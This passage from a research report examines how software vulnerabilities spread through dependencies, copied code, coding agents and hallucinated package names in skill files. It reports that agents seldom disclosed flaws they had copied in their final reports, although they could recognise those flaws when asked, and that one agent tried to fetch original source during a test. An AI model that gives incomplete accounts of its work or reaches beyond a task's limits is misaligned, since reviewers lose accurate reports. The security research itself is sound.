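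The number of packages that can reach a flaw can be much smaller than the number that depend on the flawed code. Mir and colleagues analyzed three million versions of Maven packages released between September 2021 and September 2022. About 1.1 million had a known vulnerability somewhere in their dependency trees, but only 1.2% of those could reach the vulnerable code. Roughly 2% of the versions with a vulnerable direct dependency could reach the flawed function through it, compared with fewer than 1% of those with only indirect vulnerable dependencies.

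Reachability also changes which flaws look most important. A flaw in jackson-databind, a package for reading structured data, was in the dependency trees of 233,430 package versions, and 1,153 could reach it. A flaw in dom4j, a less popular package, was in 47,820 trees, but 1,438 versions could reach it.

Other studies have found smaller reductions. *Cross-Ecosystem Vulnerability Analysis for Python Applications* (2026) examined flaws in native libraries, such as libxml2, that are bundled in Python packages. Of 3,831 packages that had pinned a vulnerable version, 312 (8%) could reach the flawed code. The study started from popular packages that could reach the flaw themselves, which probably raised the share. In *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management* (2025), the analysis reduced 121 warnings for twelve popular projects written in Go to 31. The Go vulnerability database lists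 the affected functions, but most warnings for other languages don't, so this kind of check is hard to automate for them.

These percentages don't measure the share of programs that an attacker could break into. Even when a chain of calls reaches the flawed function, an attacker may not be able to supply the harmful input. Mir and colleagues also counted every function changed by a fix as vulnerable, although some may have been harmless. A map of calls can also undercount affected programs, because it can miss calls that a program constructs only while it runs. A flawed function that a program can't reach is still installed, so a later change to the program can start calling it.

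### AI-written flaws in published packages

An installer relies on names, version numbers and folders, so it handles an AI-written flaw the same way as a human one. That is a strong reason to expect AI-written flaws to spread through dependencies, but none of the studies above traces a flaw from an AI system's output to the programs that depend on it. Vibe Security Radar's procedure does not include counting dependents. Spread through dependencies is therefore proven for human errors but only inferred for AI-introduced ones.

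How far an AI-written flaw spreads probably depends mostly on which package it is in. If AI-written flaws were distributed like the flaws in Hasan and colleagues' data, a typical one would reach about nine projects and a very few would reach thousands. Nobody has shown that they are distributed that way, and maintainers of heavily used packages may review AI-written code more carefully than other maintainers do.

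### How AI tools choose package versions

AI tools can also bring flaws into a project by choosing the packages it depends on. Choosing a release that already has a published warning against it is a new mistake. If an AI tool made the choice, the mistake counts as AI-introduced, even though a person may well have written the flaw in the package.

In *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave ten language models 1,000 programming questions from Stack Overflow. When they asked for Python code with a version number beside each package, between 37% and 56% of the answers, depending on the model, included at least one version with a known vulnerability. Most of the vulnerabilities were public before the model's training data ended. One answer used version 41.0.3 of the cryptography package, which installs normally but has seven known vulnerabilities.

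In that format, installers could not normally fetch 9% to 21% of the versions the models named, because the versions had never existed, their developers had withdrawn them, or PyPI did not have the package. The paper defines this rate in two slightly different ways, so the exact figures are uncertain.

These results overstate how often the models' own choices cause the problem. The study included only packages with at least one vulnerability on record, and even the newest releases of those were often vulnerable. In a second format, the models listed a program's packages in a separate file, often without versions, and the researchers filled each gap with the newest release available in February 2026. GPT-5.4 gave a version for only 6% of its packages in this format, yet 22% of the resulting versions had a known vulnerability, so most of the vulnerable ones must have been newest releases. In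 this format, 28% of its answers included a vulnerable version, compared with 46% when it put a version beside each package. Naming versions from memory therefore seems to account for about 18 of the 46 percentage points.

Different models tended to choose the same older releases. For numpy, a popular package for numerical work, 43% of the versions they specified were 1.24.3. If that release has a flaw, the flaw will appear in many unrelated projects as a common-cause error.

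Coding agents working on real projects do much better than these answers suggest, since they can look up current releases and see an installation fail. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) compared 33,596 pull requests by agents with 6,618 by people. When adding or updating a package, agents chose a version with an already published vulnerability 2.46% of the time, compared with 1.64% for people. For both groups, a corrected version was available in over 80% of these cases.

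The vulnerable versions that agents chose were also harder to replace. For 37% of them, the nearest corrected release had a new major version number, compared with 13% of those chosen by people. Upgrading to a new major version may break the program, and an ordinary version range won't make that upgrade automatically. Across all their changes, agents introduced 924 vulnerable versions and fixed 826, while people introduced 659 and fixed 1,975.

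Singla and colleagues caution that they don't know whether agents and people were doing the same tasks, and their totals suggest they weren't. Human pull requests averaged almost ten dependency changes each, against 1.6 for agents, so many of the human ones may have been bulk updates. The comparison reverses when counted per pull request, with about ten vulnerable versions per hundred human pull requests and fewer than three per hundred from agents. The rate per package is the fairer measure of how well each group chooses, and people do slightly better on it, but the study can't show that agents would do worse on the same work. The pull requests also date from 2025 or earlier, and agents have improved since.

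How often agents add packages is also unclear. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) found that only 1.3% of 26,760 agent pull requests added a new dependency, and that 75% of those specified a version. Using the same collection, AIDev, Singla and colleagues counted about 24,000 additions by agents. Either a few hundred pull requests added dozens of packages each, or the two studies count additions differently.

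## How flawed code is copied by people and by coding agents

In the invented example, a programmer pasted the faulty upload check into her own files. Her project doesn't list `uploads` as a dependency, so no installer will replace her copy with the corrected check from version 3.2.1. Researchers counted copies like hers long before coding agents existed, and almost all of the flaws they tracked were introduced by people. Agents copy more loosely, by writing new code that resembles code already in the project. The first controlled test of whether agents also reproduce the flaws in that existing code dates from 2026.

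### Insecure snippets in phone apps

Stack Overflow is a website where programmers answer each other's questions, often with short pieces of code that readers can paste. *An Empirical Study of C++ Vulnerabilities in Crowd-Sourced Code Examples* (2019) describes a survey of 122 developers in which 79% had copied code from the site within the past month. About half had copied it without crediting the post, so nothing in their code links to the post if it is later corrected.

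Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues (2017), in *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?*, looked for insecure Stack Overflow code in Android apps. They collected 3,834 different snippets that dealt with encryption, secure connections and similar matters. They judged 1,360 by hand, trained a classifier on the results, and used it to identify 1,161 insecure snippets in the whole collection. They then searched 1,305,820 free apps from Google's store for code with the same structure and found at least one insecure snippet in 196,403 of them, or 15%.

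A single snippet accounts for most of that total, with matches in 180,388 apps. An app normally checks a server's certificate to confirm that it has reached the right server. The snippet replaces this check with empty functions that accept any certificate, so an attacker on the same network can pose as the server and read the traffic. Stack Overflow users had posted warnings about the snippet. In general, snippets with a warning turned up in more apps than snippets without one, but the posts with warnings also had more views, so this doesn't show that warnings encouraged copying.

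A match shows that an app and a post contain the same code, but both could have taken it from a third source, which Fischer and colleagues acknowledge but think unlikely. The origin is least certain for the certificate snippet. Of the 183,268 apps with an insecure connection snippet, 182,659 matched code in a question and only 22,040 matched code in an answer. People who ask a question usually post code they already have, so the code may have been in circulation before it reached the site. An empty certificate check is also short enough for many developers to have written it independently. So 15% of the apps contain insecure code that also appears on Stack Overflow, but the share that got it there may be smaller.

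### Copies that miss the correction

In *The Extent of Orphan Vulnerabilities from Code Reuse in Open Source Software*, Reid, Jahanshahi and Mockus call a flaw an orphan vulnerability if it remains in copied code after being fixed in another project. They traced four known flaws through World of Code, a nearly complete collection of public open-source projects, by searching for files identical to a flawed version.

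One of the flaws was in libpng, a library for reading images, whose maintainers fixed it in August 2017. The search found 112,549 projects that had at some point contained an older version of the affected file. More than three years after the fix, 63,441 of them, more than half, still had an older version, 28,376 had deleted the file, and only 458 had a version known to be corrected. The remaining 20,274 had changed the file in a way that the search could not classify. The researchers read ten of these files and found the fix in eight, so many thousands of projects had probably repaired the flaw.

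The result was very different for Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that exposed the private memory of web servers. Seven years after its discovery, 3,156 projects had the corrected file and 121 had the flawed one, including 113 that had been inactive since before the fix. Heartbleed was major news in 2014, which probably explains much of the difference.

The raw project counts are inflated because many of the projects are forks, which are copies of a whole repository that people make on GitHub to work on separately. The researchers found a newer OpenSSL flaw in 1,614 projects, but in only 132 when they counted each project and its forks as one.

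Reid, Rahkema and Walden (2023) looked for copies of 3,615 flawed files, leaving out most forks. They found copies of 83% of the files in other projects, about 3.04 million copies in some 719,000 projects. Of these copies, 94.4% never changed. Developers replaced 3.3% with the corrected version and altered the other 2.3% in ways that may or may not have removed the flaw.

Half of the copies that got the correction had it within 80 days, but the average was 459 days because some took years. Popular projects were no quicker. Half of the flaws in projects with at least 100 GitHub stars (similar to "likes") lasted more than three years. A study by Ramkisoen and colleagues, cited by He and colleagues, found a median delay of 27 weeks between variants of the same copied file.

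Not all of the three million copies give an attacker an opening. Most of the projects were tiny or abandoned, and 83% of those on GitHub had no stars. The researchers did not check whether a project used the flawed file, and they treated every version before the fix as flawed, including versions older than the flaw. But they could match only whole files, so they would have missed the pasted upload check, which was one function that the programmer put into a file of her own.

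Copied flaws had an average of 1,010 copies each, but a tenth had only one and about an eighth had more than a thousand.

### The same faulty file server in 1,756 projects

*Eradicating the Unseen* (Akhoundali, Rietveld and colleagues, 2025) gives the best history of a single copied flaw. It is the same kind of flaw as the faulty upload check, and it appears in a few lines of JavaScript that start a small web server and send visitors the files they request from a public folder. The code joins the requested address to the folder's name without checking that the resulting path stays inside the folder. In a file path, `../` means "go up one folder", so a visitor who requests `../../etc/passwd` can receive a system file from outside the public folder.

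The researchers searched GitHub for projects containing the code's typical keywords and found 40,546. A scanner marked 8,397 files as possibly flawed, and the researchers' software started about half of these programs in isolation. It placed a test file outside each program's public folder and tried to fetch it through the server, which worked in 1,756 cases. Each of these programs served a file it should have protected, so the count contains no false alarms, whereas a count of matching files might. The count is too low, however, because nine of the 30 most popular projects that did not start automatically were vulnerable when the researchers started them by hand.

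The oldest copy found was a snippet posted on GitHub in 2010. A reader pointed out the flaw in 2012. Others raised it in 2014 and 2018, and each time somebody replied that the code was safe. By the end of 2015, the same code had appeared in Mozilla's documentation for web developers, where it stayed until 2022, and on a Stack Overflow page that has since had more than 758,000 views. Several programming courses also taught it.

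People who defended the code had often tested it by trying the attack in a web browser or with curl, a command-line program for fetching web pages. Both remove the `../` from an address before sending it, so the server never received the attack and the code seemed safe. An attacker can use a program that sends the address unchanged. Additional reviewers added very little protection because everyone relied on the same faulty test. This kept s, the share of reuses in which the error passes unnoticed in the formula R = m × s, high for over a decade.

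Akhoundali and colleagues reconstructed this history from dates and code similarity. They could not show that each of the 1,756 projects took the code from one of these sources, and some developers may have written the same short server independently.

They also asked eight chatbots to write such a server, ten times each. When the prompt didn't mention security, 76 of the 80 answers were vulnerable. When they then asked the chatbots to make the code secure, 42 were still vulnerable. When they asked for a secure server from the start, 56 were vulnerable. The chatbots included GPT-3.5 and other models that companies have long since replaced, so these figures are weak evidence about current ones. The researchers conclude that the models learned the flaw from its many copies. That is plausible, but a model could also make this mistake because the insecure version is the shortest one that works.

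### How many owners fix a copied flaw

Since dependency scanners miss copied code, researchers contacted owners themselves. Their success depended heavily on whom they approached.

| Study | Whom they told | How many fixed the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Reid, Jahanshahi and Mockus | Owners of 82 recently active projects with the libpng flaw, each sent a patch | 8 (10%) within two weeks |
| Reid, Rahkema and Walden | Popular projects with a published security contact | Half within a month |
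| Akhoundali and colleagues | 433 projects, each sent a public pull request with a patch | 50 (12%) |
| Akhoundali and colleagues | 31 very popular projects, told privately | 13 (42%) |

Of the 82 owners of code with the libpng flaw, 72 did not respond within the two weeks, and two replied that they would keep the flawed code. Some of the owners whom Akhoundali and colleagues contacted mistook the message for spam. Others said that they no longer maintained the project or used the server only for testing.

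The researchers chose projects that were active, popular, or at least still maintained, so these rates would be lower for copied flaws in general. Akhoundali and colleagues did not contact most of the unpopular or abandoned projects, and anyone can still copy the flawed code from those.

### How agents learn from nearby code

When a developer asks a coding agent for a new feature, the agent usually first reads other files in the project to see how they handle similar jobs. This helps it write code that fits in, but the code it reads may be flawed.

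Pearce and colleagues found that the security of GitHub Copilot's completions changed depending on whether the example functions in the prompt were secure or vulnerable. According to Sun and colleagues, *Tab, Tab, Bug* (2026) showed that editors that suggest a programmer's next change could include in their suggestions insecure code the programmer had recently worked on. After these experiments on simpler tools, Sun and colleagues were the first to test agents that explore a project and choose their own examples.

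They gave each agent identical tasks, varied only the similar code nearby, and compared P, the share of its attempts that worked and passed the security tests, under different conditions:

harm = P(no neighbours) − P(insecure neighbours)

benefit = P(secure neighbours) − P(no neighbours)

gap = P(secure neighbours) − P(insecure neighbours) = harm + benefit

They ran two experiments, one with small web applications that they could control completely and one with real software.

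### Web applications next to insecure ones

The first experiment had 96 tasks, made by combining 24 descriptions of a web application's server side with four programming frameworks. The agent had to build each application in a separate folder. Neighbouring folders held up to five finished applications that the new one did not need. Each finished application could have at least one of the same types of flaw as the new one, such as leaking files from outside a public folder or storing passwords badly.

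To make the neighbours, the researchers had two AI models write several versions of each application. They chose the version that worked best, breaking ties in favour of the one with more security flaws. They prepared a patch for each type of flaw and checked every patch by hand. A neighbour was secure with all the patches in place, and removing them made it insecure without changing what it did.

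The table shows how the neighbours changed each agent's score, in percentage points. Each agent attempted every task three times under each condition.

| Agent | Insecure neighbours | Secure neighbours | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 | −4.5 | +1.4 | 5.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −2.1 | +2.8 | 4.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −3.5 | +9.0 | 12.5 |
| Average | −3.4 | +4.4 | 7.8 |

The average harm of 3.4 points is small enough for chance to matter. With 288 attempts per agent under each condition, the standard error of a difference could be as large as four points for a single agent and 2.4 for all three together. The 7.8-point gap between secure and insecure neighbours is much harder to explain by chance. The effects also grew in both directions when the researchers raised the number of neighbours from one to five, as they should if the agents were learning from them. (For that comparison, they had told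 the agents to follow the style of the existing code.)

Another test helps to show whether the agents copied particular flaws or became generally careless after reading bad code. When the neighbours had only types of flaw that could not occur in the new application, the agents' scores changed little and in no consistent direction. When the types matched, the new code mostly had the same flaws as its neighbours. These results fit copying much better than carelessness.

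### Missing code in real projects

The second experiment used five established projects written in C and C++, including the video software FFmpeg and Ghostscript, which displays and prints PDF files. In these languages, a program that writes past the end of its reserved memory can crash or let an attacker take control. The researchers removed a section of code where such a flaw had once occurred and asked the agent to rewrite it from a short description. Similar code elsewhere in the project either contained the necessary safety check or lacked it. The researchers then built the program and ran it on an input known to trigger the original flaw.

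One task came from OpenSC, which lets computers work with smart cards. The agent had to write code that adds an identifier to the end of a file path. Another file did nearly the same job for a different type of card. In the secure version of the project, that file first checked that there was room for the identifier. GPT-5.6 Sol read the file in both versions and included the check in its own code only when the file had it. The attack worked on the code without the check.

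There were 20 such pairs of tasks, and each of five agents attempted every version five times. All five scored lower when the similar code was insecure, by 25 to 49 points and by 35.4 on average. GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell the most, from 91% to 42%. The newer Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra took part only in this experiment, and they copied flaws too.

The 35.4-point gap in real projects compares insecure code with secure code, whereas the 3.4-point gap in the web applications compares insecure code with having no neighbours, so the two figures do not show that insecure code does ten times as much harm in real projects. The researchers could not remove the surrounding code in real projects because the agent needs it to do the job, so nobody can tell how much of the 35.4 points is harm from insecure code and how much is benefit from secure code. The comparable figure from the first experiment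 is 7.8 points, which is still less than a quarter of the gap in real projects. Sun and colleagues attribute this difference to the agents' greater reliance on existing code when the task requires it, although the two experiments also differ in their programming languages, types of flaw and tests.

### What instructions change

Developers often tell agents to follow the style of the existing code. Sun and colleagues found that this instruction made the agents copy more. In the web applications, secure neighbouring code helped more than it did without the instruction, and insecure neighbouring code did more harm, doubling GLM 5.3's loss from 4.5 to 9.0 points. In the C and C++ projects, the gap between the effects of secure and insecure code widened for every agent, to between 39 and 55 points.

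When the agents were told to be careful with existing code and not to bring in its bugs, the gap narrowed for all five in the C and C++ projects. In web applications, the warning removed the harm for Claude Opus 5, reduced it for GLM 5.3 and made no difference for GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with no instruction. It also made secure neighbouring code less helpful than it was under the instruction to follow the existing style. The agents seem to have relied less on all the existing code, when it would have been better to reject only the insecure parts.

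A general reminder to follow good security practice worked fairly well. It raised scores in the C and C++ projects whether the surrounding code was secure or not. GPT-5.6 Sol's score next to insecure code rose from 42% to 68%, but that was still 32 points below its score next to secure code. With either the reminder or the warning, the five agents still scored 11 to 32 points lower next to insecure code than next to secure code. Adding a sentence to a prompt takes so little effort that developers have good reason to do it, but they can't rely on it to stop agents from copying insecure code.

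### Agents often recognise the flaw afterwards

The agents often knew enough to recognize their own mistakes. The researchers asked three of the agents whether the flawed code each had written in the C and C++ projects contained any bugs. On average, the agents identified the specific flaw in 69.9% of cases. In a separate copy of the conversation, the researchers asked each agent why it had written the code that way. In 76.5% of cases, the agent answered that it had followed other code in the project, and that other code had a similar flaw.

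The agents rarely mentioned the flaw unless asked. In final reports on flawed code, Claude Opus 5.5 warned about the flaw 11.8% of the time, Claude Opus 5 did so 5.9% of the time, and the other three agents never did.

Asking the same agent to check the code again could therefore catch many copied flaws before anyone accepts it. The experiment does not show how many false alarms these checks would raise, because the researchers asked only about code they knew to be flawed. If the agent also reported bugs in most sound code, its checks would be much less useful.

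The 76.5% figure also needs some caution, because a language model's explanation of its own output may be a plausible story made up afterwards. The main evidence that the agents copied is that their scores changed when only the nearby code changed, and the explanations are consistent with this.

### How far the results apply

The experiments are strong evidence that current agents can copy flaws from the code around them, but weaker evidence of how often this happens in everyday work, because the researchers chose conditions in which copying was likely.

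The 20 pairs are a small and selective sample. Sun and colleagues started from 1,507 known flaws and kept the 804 that were fixed by changing a single function. For 253 of those, a search found similar code elsewhere in the project. They examined about 50 by hand and used 20. An agent can't copy a flaw from similar code if there isn't any, so the average effect over all programming tasks is probably well below 35.4 points.

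The surrounding code was also partly artificial. In each C or C++ pair, one version was the original project, and the researchers made the other by adding or removing safety checks. In the web applications, either every selected neighbour was insecure in all the relevant ways or none was. Real projects often contain both good and bad examples of the same thing, and an agent that sees both may choose the good one.

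The agents may have memorized some of the original code, since the C and C++ projects are public. In half of its attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to download the original source but couldn't, because the researchers had cut off the network. Memorization could have raised or lowered the scores overall, but it can't easily explain the gap between the two versions, because the task was the same in both.

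The researchers did not give the tasks to human programmers. People also follow the examples around them, as the file server's history shows, and nobody knows whether agents copy flaws more often than people do.

None of these studies traces an AI-introduced error from an agent's output into a real project's accepted code and from there into another agent's work. The web application experiment comes closest, because AI models wrote the neighbouring code, but the researchers then selected and edited it. The original C and C++ flaws came from software that people had developed over many years. An agent reads a flawed function in the same way whoever wrote it, so AI-introduced errors very probably spread like this too.

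### What happens over many contributions

Sun and colleagues tested a single step, in which an agent reads existing code and writes one new piece. They warn of a cycle in which each accepted flaw becomes an example for later work, so one careless contributor could make all later code less secure. Whether flaws would multiply depends on the spread number.

Here, R is the average number of new functions to which a flaw spreads from one flawed function before somebody repairs or deletes the original. R = m × s, where m is the number of later tasks in which an agent uses the flawed function as an example, and s is the share of those tasks in which the flaw passes into the new code and survives review.

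The C and C++ experiment gives a generous guess at s. Suppose that the whole 35.4-point gap consists of copied flaws, that reviewers catch none of them, and that one flawed example is enough to cause the effect. Then s = 0.354, and R passes one as soon as agents use each flawed function as an example for three tasks:

R = 3 × 0.354 = 1.06

If the effect instead requires five flawed examples together, each is responsible for a fifth of it, s falls to about 0.07, and R stays below one until agents have used each function for 15 tasks. The experiment can't show which assumption is closer to the truth, and nobody has measured m.

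A fixed s may also be too simple, because the effect of the neighbouring web applications grew with their number. Each new copy of a flaw could therefore make the next one more likely. But secure code spreads in the same way, and in that experiment its effect was slightly larger than that of insecure code. As agents extend a project, it might become more secure if most of its code is sound and less secure if most of it is flawed.

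Some experiments measure how AI-written code changes over many rounds of revision. In *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026), agents wrote a program and then extended it several times as the requirements grew. Each time, the agent started with its earlier code but no memory of the conversation. In 77% of the runs, a growing share of the program's complexity ended up in functions that were already too complicated. Asking for better code made the first version cleaner but did not slow the decline. The benchmark did not test security.

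Two security studies had models rewrite code repeatedly. *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (2026) reports that the older model GPT-4o made code less secure in 28.6% of revision chains even when the prompts asked it to strengthen security. *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation* (2025) found that, over ten rounds, new vulnerabilities appeared at a higher rate in the later rounds. These flaws could all be new mistakes, so the increase does not show that flaws spread from one piece of code to another.

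A study of spread could start with two copies of the same project that differ in one function, which is flawed in one copy and secure in the other. Agents would carry out the same long series of tasks in both, always building on the code that reviewers had accepted so far. The researchers would need to record:

- which existing functions the agent read before each task, and which of them resembled the code it had to write, to estimate m;
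- how often the new code had the same flaw and passed review, to estimate s;
- how long each flawed function lasted before somebody repaired or deleted it, since that limits m;
- how many flaws of the same type appeared in the copy that started out secure, since those are the agents' own mistakes and must be subtracted.

The researchers would have to repeat the series many times. Many errors die out by chance even when R is above one, so they would learn very little from a single project in which the flaw disappeared. They would also need to count descendants generation by generation. A thousand copies could all be made directly from one famous original, as may have happened with some of the files that Reid, Rahkema and Walden counted, or they could form a long chain in which each copy led to the next. If somebody corrected the original, the flaw would keep spreading only in the chain.

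## Errors in documentation, package names and agent instructions

Coding agents, like people, run commands they find in a project's documentation, so a line of text can have the same effect as a line of code. Suppose the guide for the invented `uploads` package includes the command `npx uploads-setup`. If the named package isn't on the computer, npx, a tool that comes with npm, offers to download it from the registry and runs it once the user agrees. If the name in the guide is wrong, the user normally gets an error message. But anyone can register an unused name, so the same command might later download a stranger's package.

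Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, searched the documentation and scripts of npm packages for npx commands naming packages that nobody had published. *npx Confusion* reports that Aikido registered 128 of these names, starting in July 2025, and had counted 121,539 downloads by January 2026. Three names accounted for 79% of them. Security scanners and mirror sites automatically download every new release 60 to 100 times, far too few to explain the totals for those three. Eriksen does not attribute these mistakes to AI. Some look like ordinary confusion between a tool's name and its package's name. For example, people tried to run `openapi-generator-cli`, which its developers publish as `@openapitools/openapi-generator-cli`.

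### The invented package react-codeshift

One of the names Eriksen came across, `react-codeshift`, does seem to have come from a language model that merged the names of two real packages: `jscodeshift`, a general tool for making the same change throughout a code base, and `react-codemod`, which does this for programs built with React. Eriksen's *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* describes how the name spread.

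Eriksen traced the name to a commit of 17 October 2025 in the public repository wshobson/agents. The commit added 47 AI-generated skill files, which contain text instructions that an agent loads and follows. At least two, one on modernizing React code and one on upgrading dependencies, contained commands that ran `react-codeshift`. The commands looked convincing because they included file paths like those of the real tools. Eriksen found no sign that anyone had reviewed them.

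When he registered the name on 14 January 2026, the false command was in 237 repositories. Almost all were forks, and about 100 kept the skill file in its original place. One user had copied the file into more than 30 of their own repositories. Some copies had been edited but still contained the invented name, including a Japanese translation and a version that replaced npx with a similar tool.

Eriksen's empty package had about 74 downloads on the first day and between one and four on each of the next five. He says that a package nobody uses gets no downloads after the first day, and concludes that agents were following the skill files. That is an inference, because download counts don't show who or what requested a package. People, automated tests or a few late scanners could also account for the 12 downloads after the first day. In his other article, Eriksen treats a total below about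 100 as probable noise, and the total here was 86. The continued daily downloads are better evidence than the total, but they cover only five days.

The origin and the copies are much better documented than the downloads. Here somebody has traced an apparent AI error from a dated commit to hundreds of other repositories, which none of the studies of dependencies or copied code did. Eriksen calls the spread "viral, but shallow". No prominent project adopted the command, and nobody was harmed. Most copies were direct forks of the original, and since a fork contains the whole repository, many of the people who made one had probably never seen the command. Eriksen noticed this invented name because it came up so often, so the case can't show how far such names usually spread. Aikido profits from concern about such errors, but the commit and the files are public, so others can check the origin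 and the copies.

### How skill files spread

*Skills Are Not Islands* (Jia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of public skills at 1.43 million, nine times as many as three months earlier. People often write skill files for their own use. *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?* (2026), a study of 138,133 public skill files, points out that even a well-meant file can contain unsafe commands or paths that exist only on its author's computer, and that an agent may treat the whole file as instructions.

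The skill marketplace ClawHub stores the files itself, whereas Skills.sh and SkillsDirectory link to repositories on GitHub (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026, *Malicious Or Not*). If a skill's author corrects it on GitHub, new users who follow a link get the correction, but a copy on ClawHub stays the same until someone uploads a new version. Links can also break, and Holzbauer and colleagues found that 21,800 listed skills were no longer in the repositories that the marketplaces linked to.

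Copying seems to be very common among agent skills. *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared the metadata, instructions and code of 137,470 skills from one marketplace. Of these, 14.6% were exact duplicates and 66.8% closely resembled at least one other skill. In 95.3% of the matching pairs, the two skills had different authors. Zhu and colleagues warn that similarity does not prove copying, since two authors can write similar files independently. This is especially likely if both asked the same model to write them.

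A near-copy also doesn't necessarily contain the same mistakes. Zhu and colleagues identified 938 skills with code that security scanners look for, such as passwords written into the file. Of the 16,587 matches between these skills and others, only 2,676 (16%) were with skills that had the same kind of code. The 16% is not an estimate of s, the share of reuses in which an error passes unnoticed, because the study doesn't establish which skill came first. Some of the code was also intentional, in skills for security testing.

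Skills can depend on other skills, as packages can on other packages. Jia and colleagues found that 72% of the npm packages and 73% of the PyPI packages that skills needed came in through another skill, so someone who read only the first file would not see them. These figures depend on matching each mention of a skill to the right file, which is difficult because 59% of skills share a name with another skill. Skills also lack a standard place to list their dependencies, such as a package's manifest, so a scanner has to infer them from ordinary sentences.

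### How often models invent package names

In *We Have a Package for You!* (2024), Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues set the standard baseline for how often models invent package names. They gave 16 models programming questions from Stack Overflow and model-written tasks, and collected 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages that commercial models named did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models, which anyone can download and run. The models invented 205,474 different names in all.

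In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) put the same questions to five newer models in April 2026 and collected 199,840 answers. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of package mentions used invented names, depending on the model, and 2.2% to 3.4% of answers contained at least one. The lowest rate of invented mentions among the four commercial models was 3.63%, slightly above the 3.59% of the best one from 2024. The one open model, DeepSeek V3.2, had a similar rate, 4.8%.

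Small models still do much worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models, some of them tiny, and found that 24.7% of the Python packages they named did not exist. The figure would have been 32.3% without a correction for modules that come with Python.

Churilov had to make a similar correction. Python packages are often installed under one name and imported under another. Programmers install `opencv-python`, for example, but write `import cv2`. The first three versions of Churilov's paper counted some correct import names as invented packages and relied on outdated package lists. For the fourth version, published in November 2026, he checked each name against the live registries with two methods, in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. The rates of invented names fell by about a fifth. For Claude Haiku 4.5, mentions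 of invented packages fell from 1,394 to 1,098, and import names accounted for 189 of the 296 he removed.

The rates don't show how often anyone tries to install an invented package. Churilov counted import statements as well as installation commands, and an import statement does not download anything by itself. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (Zheng, Guan and Liu, 2026) makes the same point about Rust, a programming language whose installer fetches only packages listed in the project's manifest, so an invented name in the code usually just prevents the program from building. Churilov also tested models without the tools that let coding agents catch some of these errors.

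All five models invented the same 104 package names, which makes these common-cause errors. They are under 5% of the 2,282 different invented names but account for 42% of all mentions of invented names (2,699 of 6,363). More than half of the 104 differ from a real package's name by a single character.

### Whether anyone registers the invented names

An invented name becomes more dangerous once an attacker registers it. Security researchers call this slopsquatting, a word that *slopsquatting meets dependency confusion* (2025) traces to a conversation in April 2025. The danger was already known in 2024, when the researcher Bar Lanyado noticed that models repeatedly recommended `huggingface-cli`, a package that did not exist, and published a harmless package under that name. *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* reports 30,000 downloads in three months, and Spracklen and colleagues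 add that other projects had made it a dependency. However, the real Hugging Face package contains a command called `huggingface-cli`, so some people may have guessed the name without a model's help.

An accident let Churilov test whether publishing invented names leads people to register them. On 29 April 2026, he sent PyPI's security team and the security company Socket his list of the names that all five models had invented. The list became public by mistake the next day and stayed public until 7 November. The other invented names remained private, so he could compare the two groups.

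By 7 November, someone had registered 1 of the 104 published names (1.0%) and 24 of the 2,178 unpublished ones (1.1%). Churilov's main test was limited to names that four of the five models had invented and that were similar in length and frequency. People had registered none of the 87 published names and 2 of the 101 unpublished ones. Publication had no visible effect, but the groups were so small that the study could reliably detect only a rise as large as 1% to about 10%. Few people may have seen the list, since its copy in an open archive had only 20 downloads. The result gives little idea of what would happen if a widely read website published such a list.

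Most of the 25 registrations remain unexplained. Twenty-two contained files that Churilov did not inspect, one was empty, one was a placeholder that its publisher described as a reservation, and one contained malware, which npm removed. Researchers and companies also register names to protect users, as Eriksen did, so a registration is not evidence of an attack.

These figures suggest that a user would seldom receive a newly registered package by following a model's advice. Suppose 4% of package mentions are invented and 1.1% of those use a name that someone registers within six months. That gives 0.04 × 0.011 = 0.00044, or about 4 in every 10,000 mentions, counting harmless packages as well as malicious ones. This assumes that the registered names come up as often as other invented names. Registering one name that models often invent could affect many more people.

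Churilov found that at least 23 of the package names that models suggested had hosted malware before the test, which the registries had since removed. Thirteen were on npm and ten on PyPI. The models may have been repeating these names from their training data.

Checking that a package exists would not catch every bad suggestion. *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026), a small study of models that people can run on their own computers, flagged 179 package suggestions as inventions, but half of them already existed on PyPI. Raj and Sahu describe these as low-quality lookalikes, though they classified packages mainly by their number of maintainers and whether they linked to GitHub. One name, `pil`, accounted for 36 of the roughly 90 flags on existing packages, and it is also the import name of the real package Pillow. The true share of lookalikes is therefore probably much lower.

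### Mistakes in AI-written documentation and project guides

Researchers have measured invented package names far more thoroughly than other mistakes in AI-written text about software. *RubberDuckBench* (2026) asked AI assistants 15 questions about real code, and on average their answers to 58.3% of the questions contained invented facts. That is a small number of questions, and some of the models tested, such as o3, are now old.

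*Evaluating the Use of LLMs for Documentation to Code Traceability* (2025) had models explain how passages of documentation related to the code they described. The models identified the basic relationship more than 97% of the time, but in most of the tests, fewer than 58% of their explanations were both complete and precise. An incomplete explanation isn't necessarily false, but some explanations did contain errors, such as applying a pattern from one part of a program to another where it didn't belong.

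Neither study examined code comments or documentation that people had accepted and published. The closest measurement of published text comes from project guides, which are files, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that tell an agent how a project is organized and how to work on it. Agents load them at the start of each session. Many developers have an agent write the first version, and *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026) describes how that version can become permanent because nobody revises it.

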